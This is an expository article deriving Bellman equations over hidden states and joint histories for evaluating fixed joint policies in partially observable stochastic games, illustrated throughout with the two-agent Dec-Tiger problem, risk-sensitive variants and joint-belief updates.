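# Bellman equations for the value of a fixed joint policy in partially observable multi-agent games

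## The game, its histories and a fixed joint policy

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several agents acting over a series of time steps in a world whose state none of them sees directly. The agents' actions together change that state, and each agent receives only its own, possibly noisy, signals about it. Researchers have used models of this kind for robots that share a building without a constant radio link, sensors that must decide separately when to switch on, and computers that send messages over one shared channel.

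A policy is a rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Once every agent has a policy, the game becomes a random process with no choices left open, and each agent's expected total reward is a definite number. One usually calculates this number with a Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the expected reward now plus the expected value of the next situation. If the game has a finite number of steps, one solves the equation backwards from the last step. The situation can simply be the state when a single agent sees the state, but it needs a more careful definition when there are several agents who don't.

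### The model

A POSG consists of:

- agents i = 1, …, n;
- a finite set of states s, with an initial distribution b_0(s);
- a finite set of actions for each agent, so that one action a_i from each makes up a joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n);
- a finite set of observations for each agent, combined in the same way into a joint observation o;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, and observation probabilities P(o | a, s′);
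- a reward r_i(s, a) for each agent i;
- a horizon T, the number of time steps, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t.

*Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues) gives this definition without the discount, and *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (Cunha, Castellini and colleagues, 2023) includes one. With a finite horizon, γ may equal 1, which means no discounting. The transition and observation probabilities usually appear as a product, P(s′, o | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) P(o | a, s′).

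Given the current state and joint action, the next state and observations do not depend on earlier states or actions. This is the Markov property. The observation probabilities are joint across agents, so one agent's errors may be correlated with another's. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, keeps the definition this general because correlated noise is common in practice.

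When all agents receive the same reward, the game is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) analyses the difficulty of this model. A shared reward changes which joint policies are good but not the probabilities of states and observations, so calculations of those probabilities carry over between the two models.

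Every formula built on the model depends on the order of events within a time step. At time t, in state s_t, the agents choose their actions simultaneously, each based on its own past actions and observations. Agent i then receives the reward r_i(s_t, a_t), where a_t is the joint action. The state changes to s_{t+1}, which produces the joint observation o_{t+1}, and each agent sees only its own component. An observation is therefore about the new state, and the agents take their first action before they have observed anything. They take their last action at time T−1, and the state and observation that follow it don't affect the value.

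The agents do not see their rewards. Because a reward could reveal information about the state, *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) requires that any reward the agents are supposed to notice also be included in their observations.

### The two-agent tiger problem

The standard small example is Dec-Tiger. In *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, Nair, Tambe and colleagues adapted it from an older puzzle for one agent. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, so there are two states, tiger left and tiger right, each with initial probability 1/2. Each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. After acting, each agent hears the tiger on the left or on the right.

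If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent hears the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Both hear correctly with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, exactly one does with probability 0.255, and both are wrong with probability 0.0225. If either agent opens a door, the tiger's position resets to left or right with equal probability, and what the agents hear next gives no information about where it is.

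The reward is common to both agents, which makes Dec-Tiger a Dec-POMDP:

| Joint action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the safe door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the safe door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Most of these rewards are sums of simple terms: −1 for each agent that listens, +10 for each agent that opens the treasure's door, and −100 for an agent that opens the tiger's door alone. The exceptions are the rewards when both agents open a door and at least one finds the tiger. Opening the tiger's door together gives only −50, and opening different doors gives −100, with nothing added for the treasure that one agent has found. The agents therefore do better by acting alike, even when they guess wrong. Nair and colleagues also tried a second reward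 table with a smaller penalty for a joint mistake, but Oliehoek and Amato use the table above.

The game does not stop when a door opens. An agent who is listening while its partner opens a door hears a sound as usual and cannot tell that the door was opened. Even an agent who opens the tiger's door gets no signal that the tiger was there. In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) concede that ending the episode when a door opens, or at least letting the agents notice, would arguably be more natural.

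### Histories and policies

Agent i's individual history at time t is the list of its own past actions and observations,

h_i = (a_{i,0}, o_{i,1}, a_{i,1}, o_{i,2}, …, a_{i,t−1}, o_{i,t}).

The joint history h is the tuple of all the agents' individual histories. It is empty at time 0, and if the agents take joint action a after h and then receive joint observation o, it becomes hao. It does not include the hidden states. During play, no agent knows the joint history because each knows only its own history, but someone analysing the game from outside can combine them.

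The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of steps. In Dec-Tiger, each agent has three actions and two observations, so it has 6 possible individual histories after one step and 36 after two. The two agents therefore have 36² = 1,296 possible joint histories after two steps.

A policy π_i assigns to each individual history either one action or a probability distribution over actions, written π_i(a_i | h_i). The part of it that applies at a single time step is a decision rule, so a policy for horizon T is a sequence of T decision rules. (Finite-state controllers, which store a limited memory in place of the full history, are a variant for long or endless games.) A joint policy π has one policy per agent, and the probability of a joint action after joint history h is the product

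π(a | h) = π_1(a_1 | h_1) × … × π_n(a_n | h_n).

An agent with a deterministic policy, which never randomises, needs to remember only its observations, because together with the policy they determine its past actions. The policy fixes the first action, the first observation then determines the second action, the first two observations determine the third, and so on. After two steps of Dec-Tiger, an agent therefore has 4 possible observation histories, compared with 36 histories that include actions as well.

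The shortcut fails when the policy randomises. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at time 0 to decide whether to listen or open the left door, and then hears the tiger on the left. The sound is 85 per cent reliable if the agent and its partner both listened, but carries no information if the agent opened the door. To treat the two cases differently, the agent has to remember which action it took, which is why Oliehoek and colleagues define randomised policies on histories of both actions and observations.

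An agent can also do all its randomising before play, by drawing one deterministic policy at random and following it throughout. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that a distribution over deterministic policies can reproduce any step-by-step randomising in games where agents never forget what they have done or seen, and POSGs have this property. Bernstein and colleagues rely on this result in their work on dynamic programming for POSGs.

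A deterministic joint policy maps joint observation histories to joint actions, with each agent's action depending only on that agent's own history. Most maps from joint histories to joint actions do not meet this condition. For example, two agents cannot follow the rule "both open the right door if both heard the tiger on the left, otherwise both listen" without communicating, because each would need to know what the other heard. At time 1 in Dec-Tiger there are 4 joint observation histories and 9 joint actions, hence 9⁴ = 6,561 maps. Each agent has 3² = 9 decision rules, so only 9 × 9 = 81 of those maps meet the condition. The product formula expresses the same restriction for randomised policies. Each factor depends on only one agent's history, and the agents' choices are statistically independent given the joint history.

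The joint policy that serves as the running example lasts three steps, and both agents follow the same rule:

- at time 0, listen;
- at time 1, listen again, whatever the first sound was;
- at time 2, open the right door after hearing the tiger on the left twice, open the left door after hearing it on the right twice, and listen if the two sounds disagreed.

"Twice" refers to the two sounds the agent itself hears. The agents don't share what they hear, so one may hear left twice while the other hears right twice, and they then open different doors. According to Oliehoek and Amato, this joint policy is optimal for a horizon of three.

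### The number to compute

For agent i, the value of a joint policy π is the expected discounted sum of that agent's rewards from the initial distribution on:

V_i(π) = E[ r_i(s_0, a_0) + γ r_i(s_1, a_1) + … + γ^{T−1} r_i(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) | b_0, π ].

The expectation is over states and observations, and also over actions if the policies are stochastic. In a Dec-POMDP, all agents share one value, V(π). The discount factor γ is 1 in Dec-Tiger, which has a short horizon.

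Policy evaluation means computing V_i(π) for a fixed joint policy π. It is separate from optimisation, which searches for a better policy. In three-step Dec-Tiger, each agent has three actions and 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories, so it has 3⁷ = 2,187 deterministic policies. The two agents therefore have 2,187² = 4,782,969 deterministic joint policies, which are evaluated one at a time.

When the agents have different rewards, a joint policy that is best for one agent may be bad for another, so it is no longer clear what optimising the joint policy means. One then has to look for something like a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Evaluating a fixed joint policy avoids this problem because it gives one number for each agent, whether or not their rewards differ.

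Having separate agents also does not affect evaluation, because the joint policy already specifies how they act after every joint history. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman use this in a proof by treating a Dec-POMDP with a fixed joint policy as a problem with a single hypothetical agent who receives the whole joint observation and follows a fixed policy. The expected reward is the same in both problems.

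### When the state is visible, and when it isn't

The simplest Bellman equation belongs to the Markov decision process (MDP), in which one agent sees the state exactly before each action. Its decision rules can then depend on the state, π_t(a | s), and the value V_t(s) is the expected discounted reward from time t on, starting in s:

V_t(s) = Σ_a π_t(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′) ], with V_T(s) = 0.

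Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* is the standard textbook account of Bellman equations. *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto* (Flemming, 2024) supplies the proofs missing from the book.

A small case from Garrido-Merchán shows the equation at work. A corridor has three cells, L, M and R, and the agent always tries to step right. The step succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Entering R pays 1, after which nothing more happens, and γ is 0.9. Suppose there are two steps. At the last one, V_1(M) = 0.8 and V_1(L) = 0. One step earlier,

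V_0(M) = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.944,

V_0(L) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.576.

With no time limit the same policy is worth 0.976 from M and 0.857 from L.

The current state is enough here because the policy, the reward and the next state depend on the past only through the current state. An agent that has reached M at time 1 faces the same future however it got there.

In a POSG, the reward and the next state still depend on the past only through the current state and joint action, but the joint action depends on the history. Suppose the tiger is on the left at the last step of the three-step policy. If both agents have heard left twice, they open the right door together and earn 20. If both have heard right twice, they open the tiger's door and lose 50. If one has heard left twice and the other has heard one sound from each side, the reward is 9. The state is the same in all three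 cases but the rewards differ, so a single value V_2(tiger left) cannot represent them all.

Averages of the joint policy's value over the histories for each state do not, in general, satisfy a Bellman equation of their own, because even when the next state is known, the current state can carry information about what the agents have observed, and so about what they will do.

A single agent that cannot observe the state can replace its history with a belief, a probability distribution over states, and act optimally using only that belief. Garrido-Merchán explains that this fails with two agents because each must also predict the other's actions, which depend on a history it has not seen.

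Evaluation faces a more basic obstacle, even with one agent, because a fixed policy can act differently after histories that support the same belief. For example, hearing left and then right supports the same belief as hearing right and then left, but a policy can open a door after one sequence and listen after the other.

The joint history alone does not determine the reward either. Two agents who have both heard left twice will open the right door, and they earn 20 if the tiger is on the left but lose 50 if it is on the right. Given both the hidden state and the joint history, the fixed policy determines the probabilities of the next joint action, and the model determines the probabilities of everything that follows. The recursion for a POSG therefore assigns a value to each pair of hidden state and joint history.

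## The Bellman equation over hidden states and joint histories

Take a fixed joint policy π and one agent i. The history-state value V_t(s,h) is the reward that agent i can expect from time t on when the hidden state is s, the joint history is h and every agent follows π:

V_t(s,h) = E[ r_i(s_t, a_t) + γ r_i(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + γ^{T−1−t} r_i(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) | s_t = s, h_t = h, π ].

Discounting restarts at time t, so the reward at t is not discounted. Each agent i has its own value function, but the index i is omitted from V to make the formulas easier to read. The subscript t is only a reminder, since the length of h already gives the time.

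In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2021) give the reason for using both the history and the state in the single-agent case. The history determines the agent's future behavior, and the state determines the environment's.

History-state values satisfy the recursion

V_t(s,h) = Σ_a π(a | h) [ r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′,o} P(s′,o | s,a) V_{t+1}(s′,hao) ], with V_T = 0.

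The outer sum averages over the joint actions that the agents may take after h. For each joint action, the bracket contains the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state-history pair, averaged over the next state and joint observation. The next history, hao, is h with the new joint action and joint observation added.

Cunha and colleagues prove this recursion for POSGs, with one equation per agent. Oliehoek and Amato give it for Dec-POMDPs with deterministic policies, where observation histories are enough. *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (Lee and Jiang, 2019) restates that version as the Bellman equation of a Dec-POMDP and uses it to translate Dec-POMDPs into logical formulas with random variables. With one agent, the recursion becomes the equation that Baisero and Amato use.

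The bracket also has a name of its own, the action value:

Q_t(s,h,a) = r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′,o} P(s′,o | s,a) V_{t+1}(s′,hao), so that V_t(s,h) = Σ_a π(a | h) Q_t(s,h,a).

It is the expected reward if the agents take joint action a now, regardless of what π prescribes, and follow π from time t+1 on. It therefore depends on the decision rules for later steps but not on the one for time t.

Some authors start the recursion in a slightly different place. Cunha and colleagues set the value after the last step to zero, while Oliehoek and Amato, like Lee and Jiang, set the value at the last step to the immediate reward. These are the same condition. If V_T = 0, the inner sum disappears at t = T−1 and leaves

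V_{T−1}(s,h) = Σ_a π(a | h) r_i(s,a),

which for a deterministic policy is just r_i(s, π(h)). Starting from zero avoids a separate formula for the last step. It also makes it easy to add a bonus for the state in which the game ends, because one only has to replace the zero by that bonus.

### Why the recursion gives the expected reward

Write G_t for the discounted sum of agent i's rewards from time t on. Then G_t = r_i(s_t, a_t) + γ G_{t+1}, and G_T = 0. We need to show that V_t(s,h), computed backwards from V_T = 0, equals the expectation of G_t given s and h, which is how the value was defined.

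At time T both are zero. Suppose the claim holds at time t+1 for every state and joint history, and consider time t.

1. Split off the first reward. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the expected G_t is the expected reward at time t plus γ times the expected G_{t+1}. After h, the agents take joint action a with probability π(a | h), so the expected reward at time t is Σ_a π(a | h) r_i(s,a).
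2. Condition on the next pair. The step leads to joint action a, next state s′ and joint observation o with probability π(a | h) P(s′,o | s,a). One can take the expected G_{t+1} for each of these outcomes separately and then average. Once s′ and hao are given, the old state s makes no further difference, because the later actions depend on hao and what follows, and the later states depend on s′ and those actions.
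3. Apply the induction hypothesis. The expected G_{t+1} given s′ and hao is V_{t+1}(s′,hao), by the supposition about time t+1.

Combining the terms gives the right-hand side of the recursion, so the claim also holds at time t. Repeating the argument proves it for every earlier time, back to time 0. Cunha and colleagues start their induction at T−1 instead of T, but their proof is otherwise the same.

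The value of the joint policy is the average of the state values at time 0, when the joint history is empty, weighted by the initial state probabilities: V_i(π) = Σ_s b_0(s) V_0(s,∅).

### A Markov chain on pairs

The proof works because the pair (s,h) moves to (s′,hao) with probability

π(a | h) P(s′,o | s,a),

and this depends on nothing except the current pair and the next one. A random process of this kind, in which the present position contains everything relevant to the next move, is a Markov chain. Oliehoek and Amato make the point in one sentence: fixing the joint policy turns the Dec-POMDP into a Markov chain. The chain moves at random and pays a reward at each step.

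Every step makes the history longer, so the chain never visits the same pair of hidden state and joint history twice, and it always stops after T steps. One backward pass is therefore enough to compute the values. In an ordinary MDP with no time limit, the chain can return to a state, and the value of that state then appears on both sides of its own equation.

When the agents have different rewards, they still share this chain, and only the rewards along it differ. Each agent therefore has its own recursion, which one can solve without knowing the other agents' values. Each agent's values are linear in its rewards, so doubling the rewards doubles the values, and adding two reward functions adds their values. In a two-player zero-sum game, the second player's values are the first player's with the sign reversed.

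The derivation does not use Bayes' rule, which is prominent elsewhere in the theory. Each pair of a hidden state and a joint history already contains the state, so nobody has to infer it from the history, and the recursion over pairs contains no division. Aras and Dutech (2014), in *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs*, instead evaluate a fixed joint policy with a recursion that replaces the state with a probability distribution over states. They have to update that distribution after every joint observation, which means dividing by the probability of the observation.

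The derivation uses the probability π(a | h) of a joint action after a joint history, but it does not use decentralisation, which makes this probability a product of the agents' separate probabilities. The same recursion would therefore evaluate a single controller that saw every agent's observations and chose all the actions.

### Dec-Tiger in full

The running example is the three-step policy for Dec-Tiger in which each agent listens twice, then opens a door only if both sounds it heard came from the same side. Suppose the tiger is on the left.

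At time 2, the last step, the value of a pair is the immediate reward. Each agent has heard two sounds, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 joint observation histories. The policy treats left-then-right the same as right-then-left, and the two agents are interchangeable, which reduces the 16 to six cases. Their values are 20, 9, −100, −2, −101 and −50, in the order of the table below.

At time 1, each agent has heard one sound, and both listen again at a cost of 2. Suppose both heard left the first time. With probability 0.7225 both hear left again and will earn 20. With probability 0.255 one of them hears right, and they will earn 9. With probability 0.0225 both hear right, so each has heard one sound from each side, and they will listen for −2. The value is

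V_1 = −2 + 0.7225 × 20 + 0.255 × 9 + 0.0225 × (−2) = 14.70.

Now suppose the first sounds differed, so that Ann, say, heard left and Bob heard right. If both now hear left, Ann opens the safe door and Bob listens. If Ann hears left again and Bob hears right again, they open different doors. If each hears the side that the other heard before, neither is sure and both listen. If both now hear right, Bob opens the tiger's door while Ann listens. In that order,

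V_1 = −2 + 0.7225 × 9 + 0.1275 × (−100) + 0.1275 × (−2) + 0.0225 × (−101) = −10.775.

If both heard right the first time, the best they can hope for under this policy is to hear left next and become unsure:

V_1 = −2 + 0.7225 × (−2) + 0.255 × (−101) + 0.0225 × (−50) = −30.325.

At time 0 the agents listen, and the three results for time 1 have probabilities 0.7225, 0.255 and 0.0225:

V_0 = −2 + 0.7225 × 14.70 + 0.255 × (−10.775) + 0.0225 × (−30.325) = 5.1908.

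With the tiger on the right, the same calculation applies with left and right exchanged.

| Time | What the agents have heard | Value, tiger left | Value, tiger right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both left twice | 20 | −50 |
| 2 | One left twice, the other one of each | 9 | −101 |
| 2 | One left twice, the other right twice | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | Both one of each | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | One right twice, the other one of each | −101 | 9 |
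| 2 | Both right twice | −50 | 20 |
| 1 | Both left | 14.70 | −30.325 |
| 1 | One left, the other right | −10.775 | −10.775 |
| 1 | Both right | −30.325 | 14.70 |
| 0 | Nothing yet | 5.1908 | 5.1908 |

The value of the joint policy is therefore 5.1908 for any initial distribution. Oliehoek and Amato state that this policy is optimal for the three-step game, so no joint policy can achieve a higher value.

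Longer games provide a check on the three-step value of 5.1908. If the agents follow the policy for three steps, forget everything and follow it for three more, the second half is also worth 5.1908 wherever the tiger is by then, so the total is 10.38. Following it three times over nine steps gives 15.57. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) compares three search methods on Dec-Tiger, and all three reach 10.38 for six steps and 15.57 for nine. At other horizons, restarting the policy doesn't fit as neatly, and the methods don't always agree.

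The same calculation works for other policies and rewards. Aras and Dutech print a table of the three-step policy with the doors swapped, so that, by their definitions of the symbols, an agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice opens the left door. They present it only as a possible policy, and the swap is probably a mistake. As printed, the policy has a value of −70.58, because the agents open the tiger's door in exactly the cases where they have heard correctly.

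A controller that hears all four sounds does much better than two separate agents. Suppose it has both agents listen twice, then open the door opposite the side most of the sounds came from, or listen again if the sounds are tied. With the tiger on the left, at least three of the four sounds are correct with probability 0.8905, exactly two with probability 0.0975, and fewer than two with probability 0.0120. The value is −4 + 0.8905 × 20 + 0.0975 × (−2) + 0.0120 × (−50), or about 13.02. Two separate agents could not carry out this rule without communicating, but the same recursion evaluates it.

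Suppose instead that the agents have separate rewards, each for its own action only: −1 for listening, +10 for opening the treasure's door and −100 for opening the tiger's. Under the original policy, each agent listens twice and then opens the treasure's door with probability 0.7225, listens with probability 0.255 and opens the tiger's door with probability 0.0225. Each agent's value is therefore −2 + 7.225 − 0.255 − 2.25 = 2.72. By linearity, the policy's value under the sum of the two agents' rewards is 5.44. The actual Dec-Tiger reward differs from that sum in two cases that can arise under this policy. It is 10 lower when the agents open different doors, which happens with probability 0.0325, and 150 higher when both open the tiger's door, which happens with probability 0.0005. These differences lower the value from 5.44 to 5.19.

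### Histories that never occur

V_t(s,h) is an expectation given that the state is s and the joint history is h, so it is undefined if s and h can never occur together. Baisero and Amato therefore define the value only for realizable pairs, which are those with a probability above zero.

A pair of hidden state and joint history can be impossible because of the policy or the model. Under the three-step policy, no agent opens a door at time 0, so every history that begins with opening a door has probability zero. An example of the model making a pair impossible is that, if the agents' hearing were perfect, the tiger could not be on the left after both had heard it on the right.

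The recursion still returns a number in both cases because it uses only π(a | h), P(s′,o | s,a) and the rewards, and never divides by the probability of reaching the pair. With perfect hearing, for example, the value at time 1 with the tiger on the left and both agents having heard right is −4. They listen again and both hear left. Each has then heard one sound from each side, so they listen once more. The value is the average amount the agents would earn from here on if the game began in state s with these histories already in their memories. One could set up that situation in a simulator and measure the average.

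The joint policy must specify what the agents do after such histories. A deterministic policy written as a table of observation histories does so if one looks up only the observations in h, ignoring the actions, which is Oliehoek and Amato's convention. Two policies that differ only after histories with probability zero produce the same play and have the same value at the start, but they can have different values at the impossible pairs.

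These values are useful for action values. Suppose the tiger is on the left and one wants to know what happens if both agents open the right door at time 0 and then follow the policy as usual. They earn 20, the tiger's position resets, and each hears a sound that means nothing. Wherever the tiger now is, both sounds are correct with probability 1/4, one is with probability 1/2, and neither is with probability 1/4, so the rest of the game is worth

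0.25 × 14.70 + 0.5 × (−10.775) + 0.25 × (−30.325) = −9.29.

The action value is 20 − 9.29 = 10.71. For opening the left door together, it is −50 − 9.29 = −59.29. Both calculations use values at time 1 after histories that the policy never produces. The value of the rest of the game, −9.29, is negative because the agents treat the meaningless sound as evidence.

### What the recursion assumes

Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, identify three general conditions for a Bellman equation to exist. First, the probabilities of what happens next must depend on the past only through a summary that can be updated step by step. Second, the total reward must split into a reward now and a total for the later steps. Third, the way of averaging over uncertain outcomes must be compatible with both the summary and the split.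 When a condition fails, one can often restore it by adding something to the state, or by changing the rewards or probabilities. They study a single agent who sees the state, but the conditions carry over to the chain on pairs, and one can alter Dec-Tiger to break them.

#### The next state and observation depend only on the current state and joint action

Suppose an agent's hearing mistakes depend on the condition of its ears, instead of occurring independently at every step. At the start, each agent has good ears with probability 0.7 and blocked ears with probability 0.3, independently of the other agent, and this never changes. Good ears always hear the correct side, and blocked ears hear either side with equal probability. An agent still hears any single sound correctly with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

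Mistakes now tend to repeat, however. An agent hears the wrong side twice with probability 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, more than three times the 0.0225 in the original game. With the tiger's position as the state and an accuracy of 0.85 at every step, the recursion still gives 5.19, but the policy's true value is −4.12. Adding the condition of each agent's ears to the state corrects this and gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states instead of two. The next sounds then depend only on the current state and joint action again, so the recursion gives the correct value.

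According to Rosas and colleagues, a repair of this kind always exists for ordinary probabilities, because one can keep as much of the past as the next step requires. In practice, the hard part is noticing that something is missing, which an accuracy of 0.85 measured one sound at a time would not reveal.

#### The joint history fixes the probabilities of the next joint action

In the recursion, π(a | h) must be the actual probability of the joint action, which may differ from the product of the agents' individual action probabilities when they share a source of randomness. Suppose one step remains, the tiger is on the left, and the agents watch the same coin toss. Both open the left door on heads and the right door on tails, so their expected reward is (−50 + 20)/2 = −15. Each agent opens either door with probability 1/2. Multiplying these probabilities would incorrectly treat the agents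 as tossing separate coins and opening different doors half the time, giving an expected reward of −57.5.

In this one-step case, the correct joint probabilities are enough. If the agents keep using the same toss over several steps, their earlier actions may reveal how the coin fell and so what they will do next. The straightforward fix is to add the result of the toss to the pair, so that the chain runs over the state, the coin and the joint history. One can instead leave the coin out and compute its probabilities from the actions in h, but this requires Bayes' rule again.

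A similar failure can occur when the history omits actions and a policy randomises, because an agent's next action may depend on an earlier action that its observations don't reveal. Oliehoek and Amato avoid this by restricting their recursion to deterministic policies. Randomised policies also avoid it as long as their action probabilities depend only on past observations.

One usually can't drop the history altogether either, because the same state can come with different action probabilities, as *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) also points out. Baisero and Amato find another problem when the value of a state also has no time index. Averaging over the agent's possible histories would then require the probability of each history given the state, in a single distribution over histories of every length, which the model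 doesn't define. One exception they identify is an agent that reacts only to its latest observation, when that observation depends only on the current state. The state then determines the action probabilities, so a value for each state makes sense.

#### The reward depends only on the current state and joint action

Some teams of robots have only one goal, to gather information, for instance about conditions in the deep ocean. *Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement* (Lauri et al., 2019) models such tasks as Dec-POMDPs in which the reward depends on the joint belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given the joint history. One example is the negative entropy of the joint belief, which is highest when the joint history determines the state with certainty.

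In Dec-Tiger, if both agents have heard left, together they would be 97 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, and the negative entropy would be −0.20 bits. If they have heard different sides, the probability that it is on the left is 1/2 and the negative entropy is −1 bit. These rewards are the same wherever the tiger is, so no function r_i(s,a) can represent them.

The recursion still holds after this change, and the pair (s, h) needs no addition, because the joint belief is a function of the joint history h, which the pair already includes. One replaces r_i(s,a) with a reward that depends on h and a. But computing the reward now requires Bayes' rule, and the joint belief is undefined after a joint history that cannot occur, so the recursion no longer gives a value there unless one adds a convention.

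Under an ordinary reward, the value of a fixed policy is linear in the initial joint belief. Lauri and colleagues prove that when the reward is a convex function of the joint belief, such as negative entropy, the value of any finite-horizon policy is also convex in the initial joint belief.

A reward that depends on earlier states is harder to handle. Suppose the agents receive a bonus at the last step if the tiger is where it was at the start. The joint history contains past actions and observations but no past states, so the current state and joint history don't determine whether the agents get the bonus. The state has to include the tiger's initial position as well.

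#### The objective is an expected sum

The proof used two properties of expectations. First, the expectation over a whole game can be found by taking the expectation over the rest of the game given the first step, then averaging the result over the possible first steps. Second, adding a known reward to an uncertain total adds the same amount to its expectation. Other summaries of an uncertain total may lack one of these properties.

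Suppose, for example, that the agents' payoff is the largest single reward in the game. The largest so far is 0, and the last reward will be +10 or −10 with equal probability. The expected payoff is 5, but a recursion that keeps only expected values gives 0, because it takes the larger of the 0 so far and the expected last reward, which is also 0. Adding the largest reward so far to the state corrects the recursion.

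A better-behaved alternative is entropic risk, which replaces the expected total E[X] by

(1/λ) log E[ exp(λX) ].

A positive λ gives extra weight to high totals and therefore favours gambles, while a negative λ gives extra weight to low totals and penalises them. As λ approaches 0, the expression approaches the ordinary expectation. Sinha and colleagues give the corresponding recursion for a fixed policy in an MDP, and an action-value version for Dec-POMDPs whose agents have limited memory. On pairs of state and joint history, with γ = 1, it becomes

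V_t(s,h) = (1/λ) log Σ_a π(a | h) Σ_{s′,o} P(s′,o | s,a) exp( λ [ r_i(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s′,hao) ] ), with V_T = 0.

It works because the exponential of a sum is a product. If W_t stands for exp(λV_t), then W_T = 1 and

W_t(s,h) = Σ_a π(a | h) exp( λ r_i(s,a) ) Σ_{s′,o} P(s′,o | s,a) W_{t+1}(s′,hao).

This is again a linear recursion over the same chain, except that rewards now multiply instead of adding. When the discount factor γ is below 1, the total for the rest of the game enters with weight γ. The next step therefore requires the value for λγ instead of λ, so one has to compute values for a series of risk parameters.

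The three-step policy for Dec-Tiger has an expected reward of 5.19. Its entropic value is 10.42 for λ = 0.05 and −43.26 for λ = −0.05. The second value is so low because the agents lose 100 or more at the last step in about 4 per cent of games. Listening three times always earns −6, so its entropic value is −6 for every λ, and a designer with λ = −0.05 would prefer that the agents never open a door. Sinha and colleagues use positive values of λ at the start of a search to evaluate policies optimistically and avoid getting stuck on mediocre ones, and then reduce λ to zero.

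Rosas and colleagues consider all objectives that apply an increasing function to the total reward, take the expectation, and then apply the inverse function. All of these objectives allow step-by-step averaging, but only the exponential family, which gives entropic risk and has the ordinary expectation as its limit, also allows a known reward to be separated from the uncertain remainder.

Conditional value at risk, a common measure in finance, has the opposite problem. It is the average over the worst outcomes, say the worst tenth. A known reward can be separated out, but the worst tenth of whole games is not the same as the worst tenth at each step. For the three-step policy in Dec-Tiger, the average over the worst tenth of games is −49.47. Applying the measure step by step gives −104.40, because it assumes bad luck at every step. Rosas and colleagues show that one can recover a recursion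 by giving the worst games more probability. But the new probabilities depend on how each game's total ranks among the others, so one can't compute them without already knowing something about those totals.

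## The value of a joint history and the joint belief

Someone who listened in on both agents in Dec-Tiger would know everything they had done and heard, but not where the tiger was. The history-state value V_t(s,h) needs both. An observer who knows only h can average it over the possible states:

V_t(h) = Σ_s b(s | h) V_t(s,h).

Here b(s | h) is the joint belief, the probability that the hidden state is s given the joint history h. The average V_t(h) is the joint-history value, agent i's expected reward from time t on, given all the agents' past actions and observations. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) gives the same relation for action values.

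The agents themselves cannot compute the joint belief during play, as Oliehoek and colleagues point out, because they don't know the joint history.

### Updating the joint belief

At the start the joint belief is the initial distribution b_0. If the agents take joint action a after h and receive joint observation o, Bayes' rule gives

b(s′ | hao) = Σ_s b(s | h) P(s′,o | s,a) / P(o | h,a),

where P(o | h,a) = Σ_s Σ_{s′} b(s | h) P(s′,o | s,a).

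The numerator is the probability that the next state is s′ and the agents observe o. The denominator is the probability that they observe o, whatever the next state.

In Dec-Tiger, suppose both agents listen at time 0 and both hear left. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.7225 = 0.36125 for tiger left and 0.5 × 0.0225 = 0.01125 for tiger right. These add up to 0.3725, so the belief that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.36125/0.3725 = 0.9698. If the agents hear different sides, the two numerators are equal and the belief stays at 0.5. As long as nobody opens a door, a left sound and a right sound cancel, whichever agent heard them. The belief therefore depends only on how many more lefts than rights the agents have heard. A surplus of two gives 0.9698, and a surplus of four gives 0.9990.

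The update uses the actions in h, but the policy π does not appear in it. To see why, write out the probability of a whole sequence of states together with the joint history:

b_0(s_0) × Π_{k=0}^{t−1} π(a_k | h_k) P(s_{k+1}, o_{k+1} | s_k, a_k).

The agents don't see the states, so the factors π(a_k | h_k) are the same for every state sequence consistent with h. Their product therefore scales the probability of every possible current state equally and cancels when we normalize. As a result, the observer's belief after a given joint history is the same under any two joint policies that can produce that history.

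For a deterministic policy, the product of these factors is either 1 or 0. Oliehoek and colleagues describe the policy's role as filtering out the histories that it could not have produced. The update still returns a belief after a history that the policy filters out, so V_t(h) is defined there too. The update fails only when the model assigns the observation probability zero, because the denominator is then zero. Aras and Dutech set every entry of the belief to zero in that case. Any other convention would also work, because the observation has zero weight in the averages that follow.

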